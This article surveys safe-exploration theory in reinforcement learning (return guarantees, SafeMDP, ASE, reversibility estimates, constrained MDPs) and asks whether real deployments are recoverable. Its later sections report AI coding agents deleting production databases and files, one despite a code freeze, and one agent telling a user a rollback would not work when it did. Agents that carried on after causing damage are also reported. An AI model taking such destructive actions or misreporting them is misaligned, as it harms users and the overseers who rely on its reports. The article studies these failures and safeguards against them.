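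After each move, the agent updates its belief and plans again with its current state as the new home, so the guarantee applies to each plan separately. If each of 100 successive plans used its full 2% risk allowance, the chance of getting back to the original start could fall to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

### Safer agents that saw more

In the first experiment, the agent explored a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. It could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it saw the heights of the squares around it. An R-max agent, adapted to prefer moves that would reveal many unknown squares, got stuck before seeing the whole map. The safe agent at first rejected one move because it had not found a return path, then classified it as safe after seeing more of the map. In random grids of up to 40 × 40 squares, the safety constraint increased the share of the map the agent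 uncovered.

The second experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Its prior belief came from satellite height maps. The table shows how much the entropy of its height model fell in 15,000 steps, which measures how much it learned.

| Required chance of return | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
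|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so a rover under even the strictest of these constraints learned more than twice as much. A rover that used the average MDP without the penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one, although its nominal safety level was 0.98. No safe exploration was possible at a level of 1. The figures come from a single area, but they show that safety constraints need not reduce exploration when an unconstrained agent would spend most of its time trapped.

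### SafeMDP

A return path is of little use if the agent damages itself on the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore requires each state the agent visits to be safe in itself and to allow a return. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that every action has a single, known outcome. The agent doesn't know the safety value r(s), which must stay above a threshold h in every state it visits.

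The agent starts in a small set of states that it knows to be safe and can travel between. It models each state's safety value r with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar states tend to have similar values. Each measurement therefore also narrows the range of plausible values for nearby states. The theory also assumes that r changes by at most L per unit of distance. If r is at least 5 in one state, the safety threshold h is 3 and L is 1 per metre, every state within 2 metres is safe.

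A new state has to pass three tests before the agent may enter it:

- Its safety value is above the threshold with high probability.
- The agent can reach it in one step from the current safe set.
- The agent can return from it to that set through states that also pass the safety test.

The agent then looks for "expanders", safe states where a favourable measurement would let it add more states to the safe set. It takes the shortest safe path to the expander whose value is most uncertain, takes a measurement there and repeats the tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and identifies the whole safely reachable region, up to a chosen accuracy ε, after finitely many measurements.

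Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The area included a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it first attempted an unsafe action.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| No preference for expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
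| No return requirement | Soon reached a state without a safe path to its next target |
| No safety requirement | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random exploration | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The rover without a safety requirement did check for a way back, but Mars was flat in its model, so a return seemed possible from every state.

The theorem does not cover this run, because the researchers used much narrower confidence intervals than it prescribes. They set the parameter β, whose square root scales the intervals, to 2, while the theorem uses

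β = 2B + 300·γ_t·log³(t/δ),

where B limits how irregular r can be, and γ_t (not a discount factor) is the most information that t measurements can provide. Even with γ_t = 1, δ = 0.05 and t = 100, this makes the intervals more than 250 times as wide. The researchers chose β = 2 to aim for safety on each iteration instead of over the whole run, and note that Moldovan and Abbeel did the same. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and useful exploration.

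Known transitions make the problem much easier than stay-or-try, because a SafeMDP agent would know from the start whether X has an exit and would only have to learn whether the journey is safe. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the approach to actions with random outcomes. It checks that the agent can return to the earlier safe set without risk of leaving the states it considers safe, even if one transition on the way goes differently than planned. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) keeps the tests for reaching a state and returning from it, but replaces the Gaussian process with a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which averages measurements and gives nearby ones more weight.

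### Practising somewhere harmless

Roderick and colleagues let the agent learn transition probabilities as well, by practising on similar but harmless actions. They compare this to a tightrope walker who rehearses on a rope a few feet above the ground. In their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), the designer tells the agent which outcomes of two actions correspond and sets an upper limit on how much their probabilities differ. For identical ropes the limit is zero, so the probabilities the agent learns on the low rope also hold for the high one.

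The agent knows all rewards in advance, including the negative ones that mark dangerous actions, so its difficulty is avoiding danger that comes later. A walker who loses balance, for example, has not yet received a negative reward but may no longer be able to avoid one.

An agent can judge an action safe only if it knows every state the action might lead to. To rule out unseen outcomes, ASE needs a known minimum τ for the probability of any possible transition. If an outcome has never occurred and the data show that its probability is below τ, ASE can treat it as impossible. With 10 states, τ = 0.01 and a 0.1% chance of error per interval, the paper's formula requires about 1.1 million observations of an action or its exact analogue. An R-max agent would have to survive such repetitions on the high rope, whereas an ASE agent can do them all on the low one.

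ASE plans an optimistic route to high reward, but follows it only if every action it might take on the way is in its safe set. Otherwise, it tries actions that would show whether the next part of the route is safe and allows a return. If no available action can show this, it marks that part as unsafe and plans a different route.

With high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and it falls more than ε below the best safe policy on only a polynomial number of steps. This is stronger than a guarantee that the risk on each step is small, because small risks add up to near-certain failure over a long run. Roderick and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is very loose. For 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it exceeds 10¹⁸ steps even without its unspecified constant.

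The experiments tested ASE on a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous states and on a platform game. The results are the average number of unsafe states each agent encountered.

| Agent | Grid of islands | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| Random exploration (ε-greedy) | 915 | 768 |
| ASE and other safe versions | 0 | 0 |

ASE also took far fewer suboptimal steps than the other safe agents because it did not check the safety of the whole environment.

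Its guarantee also relies on a communicating assumption. The agent must be able to travel between all parts of the safe region, with at least a 50% chance of completing each journey within a polynomial number of steps. Every action on the return paths must also have a close enough analogue inside the current safe set. The assumption is weaker than a finite diameter for the whole MDP, because the rest of the environment may contain traps. But the designer has to supply a safe region and analogies for which it holds.

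### Learning which actions are irreversible

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) tried to learn about irreversibility without a list of analogies. They trained a neural network to predict which of two observations from an agent's past runs came first. If a vase is never seen whole after it has been broken, breaking it is probably irreversible.

For an action a in state s, they define the empirical reversibility as the estimated probability that s comes after the resulting state s′ when both occur in a run. They prove that

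empirical reversibility ≥ ½ · (probability of returning to s under the current policy).

A value near zero therefore means that the agent hardly ever returns under its current policy, though it might be able to return under a different one. If every action has probability at least ρ in every state, a similar bound covers returns within K steps under any policy, but with the factor ρᴷ/2. In one example from the box-pushing game Sokoban, undoing a push takes at least 17 moves. For ρ = 0.1, the factor is then 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the bound is practically useless there, although the network's estimates were accurate in the experiments.

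The estimate can serve as a penalty, which the agent may accept for a large enough reward, or as a filter that rejects any action whose estimate falls below a threshold. An agent with the penalty consistently solved all 1,000 levels in a Sokoban set and did better than the same agent without the penalty. In a task called Turf, where walking on grass spoils it, an agent with the filter learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass.

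The filter for Turf had learned from the runs of an agent that moved at random. It needed examples of spoilt grass to learn that a step on grass is irreversible, and the count of zero doesn't include the grass spoilt in those runs. In stay-or-try without a return, the network could likewise learn that W always comes before X, but only from runs in which an agent had already tried. Such runs can be collected with a simulator or several copies of the agent, but not in a single life. If the filter's threshold is too low, it misses irreversible actions, and if it is too high, the agent may be unable to learn its task.

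*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises using one threshold for all situations and a fixed time window, which can miss long return paths. Its method instead updates an empirical estimate of reversibility as the agent learns and adds an explicit rollback operation. Rollback protects an agent only where the earlier state can be restored, which is not possible in stay-or-try without a return.

### Constrained MDPs and the return of the assumption

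Safety can also be defined as a limit on long-run cost, as in a constrained MDP. Such a limit doesn't require a way back from each state, but the learning proofs often assume one for the environment as a whole.

Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, study an agent that maximises its average reward while keeping the average of a safety score g at or above b. Their algorithm limits both regret and violation to the order of T^(2/3), where

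Violation(T) = (b − g₁) + … + (b − g_T).

For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, before constants and logarithms. Since the violation is a running sum, good steps cancel bad ones. With b = 0.5, a thousand steps that score 1 cancel a thousand that score 0, which is reasonable for energy use but not for crashes.

The theorem requires a weakly communicating MDP, which excludes traps. It also requires a policy that meets the constraint with a known margin, and an optimal policy with the same gain from every state and known bias spans. Such an optimal policy may not exist even without traps. Suppose one room gives all the reward, another gives all the safety score, and walking between them gives neither. The agent does best to split its time between the rooms, but any policy that switches rooms can be improved by switching less often, and a policy that never switches stays in one room.

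The proof relies on strong duality, meaning the agent can replace the constraint with a suitable penalty per unit of violation without changing the best achievable value. Yu and colleagues prove this for weakly communicating MDPs using a policy that connects all the recurrent states. A multichain MDP may have no such policy, and they leave open whether duality holds there. In stay-or-try without a return, if W had a safety score of 1, X had 0 and b were 0.9, one "try" would add 0.9 to the violation on every later step.

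Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, do cover multichain MDPs. They use the transient time B, which Zurek and Chen introduced for problems without constraints, and here it must hold for every deterministic policy. Under a further condition on the variance of values, the number of samples needed is of the same order as without constraints,

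S·A·(B + H)/ε²

if the final policy may violate the constraint by ε. If it must satisfy the constraint exactly, the number grows by a factor of 1/ζ², where ζ is the margin by which some policy can meet it. With 10 states, 4 actions, B = 1,000, H = 20 and ε = ζ = 0.1, these formulas give about 4 million and 400 million samples.

The learner again has a generative model, so the result does not cover the risks of exploration. The final policy can also be less safe than "exact" suggests, because it may be a mixture of deterministic policies. The agent draws one of these at the start and follows it forever, and the constraint applies to the average over the draws. For b = 0.5, a mixture could satisfy the constraint exactly even though half the agents stay permanently in a region with a safety score of 0.

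*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every episode, even during learning, to satisfy a limit on expected cost, and guarantees a near-optimal policy after finitely many episodes. Such a limit still allows occasional disasters. A limit of 0.01 crashes per episode, for example, could allow an average of one crash in 100 episodes.

### The price of a way back

Each of these methods needs information about danger before the agent meets it. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover knows how heights determine its movements and has a satellite map. SafeMDP starts with a set of safe states and assumes that the safety value varies smoothly, and ASE relies on its analogies. If a cliff is sharper than the Gaussian process allows for, or the high rope is more slippery than the low one, the guarantee no longer applies. The stay-or-try example shows that no algorithm can do without such information.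 With these methods, the designer has to provide it in advance and, unlike a mentor, cannot help when the agent reaches an unforeseen state.

The agent may also never reach the optimum. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses policies that return the system to a safe set, and acknowledges that an agent cannot discover safe policies that are "disconnected" from those it already knows, because it would have to run possibly unsafe ones in between. ASE is near-optimal only compared with policies that stay where a return is possible. By that standard, staying in W counts as optimal in the Good version of stay-or-try without a return, even though it earns only half the available reward. The agent gives up the other half because it requires a way back, which also protects it from the loss in the Bad version.

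An agent can do a great deal of harm before it returns home. If the Bad X leads back to W with probability 0.0001 per step, an agent that knows this will get home eventually, so trying is almost perfectly safe by Moldovan and Abbeel's main definition. Yet one try loses about 5,000 units of reward on average. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that designers can add a deadline for the return, a minimum expected reward or a limit on the risk of leaving a given set of states.

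What counts as a return also depends on how the designer defines the state. If the state contains only a helicopter's position and speed, a helicopter that cuts a power line and then lands safely has returned to its starting state. If the state includes the power line, no policy can return there after the accident. But if it also includes the fuel level, no flight is reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by how far their effects can be restored or compensated. It keeps reversibility separate from severity, since an action may allow full compensation and still cause serious harm before the compensation arrives.

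## Is the real world close enough to a communicating environment?

What an agent can undo depends partly on the people around it. They decide what to back up, who is allowed to restore it, and whether anyone is there to step in. People can therefore disagree about how much harm it does to assume a communicating environment.

The case for the assumption is that people recover from most practical mistakes. They restore files from backups, repair machines, correct wrong orders and insure what they cannot repair, so a large but finite diameter would be a fair model. Developers can also train agents in simulators and sandboxes that they can reset, and a deployed agent mostly does what it has already learned. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives this view some support. It examined 998,481 tool calls, which are an AI agent's requests to run a program or use an outside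 service. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most physical systems would break long before an agent had explored them. People learn more carefully. A novice flying a model helicopter keeps it low enough to land safely if the motor stops, and skiers avoid valleys that have no lift. Plaut and colleagues add that even superb driving after a crash cannot make up for it. They accept that developers could train agents in laboratories where every error is recoverable, but they expect any sufficiently general agent to meet new situations once deployed.

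Cohen and colleagues object to treating recoverability as an ordinary simplifying assumption. An algorithm that assumes Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the real noise is different, but one that assumes it can always recover may fail catastrophically because it disregards catastrophes.

The dispute is easier to test for a particular deployment, where one can ask how long recovery takes relative to the agent's horizon, how many of its actions are irreversible, and who suffers the consequences.

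### A deleted database at one action per second

Suppose an agent acts once per second and earns 1 per step while a database is working and 0 while it is gone. It can delete the database in one step. The database then returns with a fixed probability per step, so that recovery takes one day on average with a backup and 30 days if people have to rebuild the data by hand. With no backup and nothing to rebuild from, it never returns. This is the Bad version of stay-or-try with a larger reward in W, and the average recovery time is the diameter D.

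| | One-day restore | One-month rebuild | No backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter in steps | 86,400 | 2,592,000 | Infinite |
| Share of an eight-hour session lost | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Share of a one-year run lost | 0.3% | 8% | 100% |
| Long-run reward per step, with one deletion per year of normal service | 0.997 | 0.924 | 0 |
| Time until UCRL2's bound drops below T, for δ = 0.05 | 84 million years | 90 billion years | Never |

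The second and third rows assume that the agent deletes the database at the start. A one-day restore is almost as bad as a trap over an eight-hour session, but only a minor outage over a year. A finite diameter therefore fairly describes the company's position if it restores from backup, but the agent's own task is probably lost either way.

UCRL2's guarantee also isn't useful here, even if the diameter is finite. Even a regret bound of the best possible order, √(DSAT), without constants or logarithms, drops below T only after DSA steps. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that takes 27 years for the one-day restore and about 820 years for the one-month rebuild.

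Repeated mistakes are worse still. People who call a mistake recoverable usually mean that they can tolerate it once. If an algorithm like R-max had to try "delete" 500 times, the database would be down for a total of 500 days if each restore took a day, or 41 years if each rebuild took a month.

On the other hand, a trap does little damage on average if the agent rarely falls into it and doesn't run for long. With one deletion every ten years on average and no backup, a one-year run loses only about 5% of its expected reward, although it has a roughly 10% chance of losing the database for good.

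### How long real recoveries take

In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. At one action per second, a 30-hour recovery takes 108,000 steps.

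At first the loss looked permanent. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and PocketOS began to rebuild what it could by hand. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the hosting company, Railway, then restored the data, apparently in full. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog. A way to recover the data had therefore existed all along, but it wasn't visible to PocketOS or the agent.

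In a similar case from July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told the user a rollback would not work, but the user recovered the data.

If there is no copy, recovering deleted work can take about as long as doing it the first time. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of editing, and its *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes the loss of a year of lecture notes. Deletion is fast. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case in which an agent deleted more than 460 files per second.

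Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic count in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Among the cases where they could tell how recoverable the harm was, 31% were easy to fix, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were unrecoverable.

The 40% is not the chance that a given mistake is permanent, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a file they restored in a minute, and 49 of the 207 cases behind these figures are demonstrated attacks, not confirmed harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which has 487 records, separates harm to real parties from demonstrations for the same reason. But permanent losses clearly occur, even in software, where files are easy to copy.

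### How many actions are irreversible?

A single irreversible action can make the diameter infinite, but the share of such actions matters for estimating how often an agent will get into trouble.

*Can You Undo It?* looks at the tools available to agents rather than the calls they make. Of 536 tools on 20 servers, it labels 62.1% as having no effect and 21.5% as irreversible. Of the 203 tools labeled as having an effect, 57% are labeled irreversible. These labels are drafts, and a co-author who reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance agreed with only about half of their labels. In most disagreements, the reviewer considered the tool harder to undo than its label indicated.

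The 21.5% for tools and the 0.8% for calls are compatible because agents spend much of their time reading and editing files. The 0.8% has its own weaknesses, since Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the session, and the sample gives extra weight to long coding tasks with many small edits.

Most irreversible actions are also intended. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which the sender can't take back but which usually does no harm. At the 0.8% rate, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would take about four irreversible actions a day. If one in 1,000 of these were a serious mistake, one agent would make a serious mistake every 250 days, and a thousand such agents would make four a day.

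### Adding a way back

Engineers can sometimes delay a trap by allowing time to undo the action that leads to it. Before the PocketOS incident, a deletion through Railway's API took effect immediately, while the same deletion on its website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API. At one action per second, that leaves 172,800 steps in which to cancel a mistake.

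Someone still has to notice the harm in time. When Zhong and colleagues could tell, users noticed it immediately in 83% of cases, but the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%.

Their own remedy is a file system called YoloFS. It holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and it saves the state after each command so that the agent can go back. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS. This is good evidence that designers can make part of an agent's environment communicating without much reducing how often the agent succeeds at routine tasks.

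Restoring files doesn't work for leaked information, which made up 17% of the harmful operations in the reports. Once an agent has read a password and passed it on, restoring the file doesn't undo the leak, so YoloFS has to block such reads beforehand. According to *Can You Undo It?*, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change.

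Even a successful restoration can do harm. In one of that paper's experiments, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the later work. A merge that compared the versions kept the later work, but if both edits were on the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. A good recovery therefore needs only to reach an equally good state, and returning to exactly the same state is sometimes the wrong goal.

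### Who bears the cost?

Regret measures the reward that the learner itself fails to collect. In the PocketOS case, the rental businesses had to deal with the outage, PocketOS spent time rebuilding, and Railway restored the data. An agent accounts for such burdens on others only if its designers include them in its objective.

The agent's horizon may also be much shorter than its owner's. With γ = 0.99 and one action per second, the agent in effect looks 100 seconds ahead, so it loses at most 100 units of reward by deleting the database. Over a year, the owner loses about 86,400 units if restoring the database takes a day, 2.6 million if rebuilding it takes a month, and 31.5 million if there is no backup. If the agent got a one-time reward of 200 for finishing its task quickly by deleting the database, it would do so in all three cases.

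Insurance raises the owner's reward in X but doesn't make it possible to leave X. If the insurer paid as much as the database had earned, X would no longer be a trap for the owner, but it would still be one for a customer whose medical records had leaked.

### Sandboxes, supervision and robots without resets

The argument from sandboxes depends on the agent staying inside. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found that a misconfiguration had given supposedly isolated test environments internet access. Zhong and colleagues found a more ordinary weakness in 41 of their 290 reports. Sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, which pushed users to switch them off, and an agent inside one could still delete the project's own files.

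People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% after 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching. But interrupting an agent helps only if the user can react before the harmful action finishes, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

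A robot that gets stuck often needs a person to free it. Suppose this happens once in 500 attempts of ten seconds each. If somebody frees the robot within ten minutes, it loses about 11% of its time. If it has to wait 12 hours for the morning shift, it loses about 90%. The diameter is therefore much larger at night, even though the robot and the room are the same.

A robot may need fewer rescues if it is trained with a reset policy that returns it to its starting position. *Can You Undo It?* cites *Leave no Trace*, a 2017 paper by Eysenbach and colleagues, for the finding that learned reset policies can keep agents out of states they cannot reliably leave. But unless the robot has other information, it has to learn which states those are from failed resets, and someone has to rescue it after each one. A robot that practises without routine resets may therefore still need occasional rescue.

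### Do agents notice when an action is irreversible?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask about the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models were below 50%. Acting at random would succeed in at most 25% of pairs.

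Some agents acted before checking whether they should. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled, found no suitable seat, and reported that the rebooking had failed. Checking first would have taken one step. The benchmark doesn't only test irreversible actions, since half of its tasks just ask for information, and newer models have appeared since.

In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) tested some of these newer models on a problem in which looking can remove an option. The agent may read records and then travel back in time to change one event, but whatever it has read stays true. For example, a dance needs a dragon's head that may have been left behind. If the agent looks at a photo showing the head still in the hall, it can no longer go back and load the head onto the van. The best policy is to go back and load the head without looking at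 the photo.

The table gives the results for 30 such stories, each played 12 times per model.

| Model | Read the harmful record | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% |
| Best possible policy | 0% | 91% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet understood the rule. After reading a harmful record, they nearly always gave up the blocked change or attempted it while predicting that it would fail. When every record carried a note warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, their harmful reads fell to between 1% and 6%, even though the note didn't identify the dangerous record. They could work out the consequence but often didn't unless prompted. This suggests that warnings attached to each tool may help more than a general instruction at the start, although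 time travel is far from ordinary work.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that none of the benchmarks it discusses for agents' actions scores whether the agent kept the information needed to undo what it did. These benchmarks count a payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task.

### Does regret theory describe these agents?

Even without traps, the positive theorems behind E3, R-max and UCRL2 would not describe real-world agents, because the theorems assume a manageable number of states. A folder of 1,000 files, each either present or deleted, has more than 10³⁰⁰ states, and UCRL2's regret bound is proportional to the number of states. Plaut and colleagues point out that a real agent never sees exactly the same state twice, so its visit counts would never rise above one.

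The theorems also assume that the agent sees the full state, and Cohen and colleagues deny that this holds in the real world. The agent at PocketOS had found an access token and a command that would work, but nothing it could see revealed that there were off-site copies. Abdelwahab notes that an agent is often wrong about which system is in production and which is only for testing.

Deployed language-model agents also don't usually choose actions on the chance that they will turn out very well. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database as a step towards fixing something unrelated. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents pursued the wrong goal, went beyond their task or used a tool incorrectly. One tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the command line uses that symbol for it. Agents that explore little can therefore still do irreversible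 harm through ordinary errors.

Language models also start with information that the learner in stay-or-try lacks. Their training data includes many descriptions of what deletion does, so they need not try it to learn its effects. But they cannot learn from those descriptions whether this particular volume has a backup.

When a theorem does not apply, it may be for a reason that has nothing to do with danger:

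| Agent and environment | Do UCRL2's assumptions hold? | Is a permanent loss possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a small grid of rooms with two-way doors | Yes | No |
| Player that sees a video game as single images and restarts after losing | No, it does not see the full state | No |
| Learner in the Bad version of stay-or-try without a return | No, the diameter is infinite | Yes |
| Coding agent with access to a database that has no backup | No, for all these reasons | Yes |

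Replacing the finite table of states with a neural network would address one failed assumption but would not protect the database. A backup would, but UCRL2's theorem would still not apply.

The impossibility argument for stay-or-try applies to the real world more easily than the positive theorems do, because it holds for every algorithm. An agent that cannot find out on its own whether a volume has an off-site copy is in the same position as the learner in W, except that the agent can often ask somebody.

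Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers a class of environments broad enough to include the real world, but it applies only to agents that explore enough to become asymptotically optimal in every environment in that class. Nobody has shown that deployed language-model agents explore that much, so the theorem does not show that they will eventually destroy whatever they can reach.
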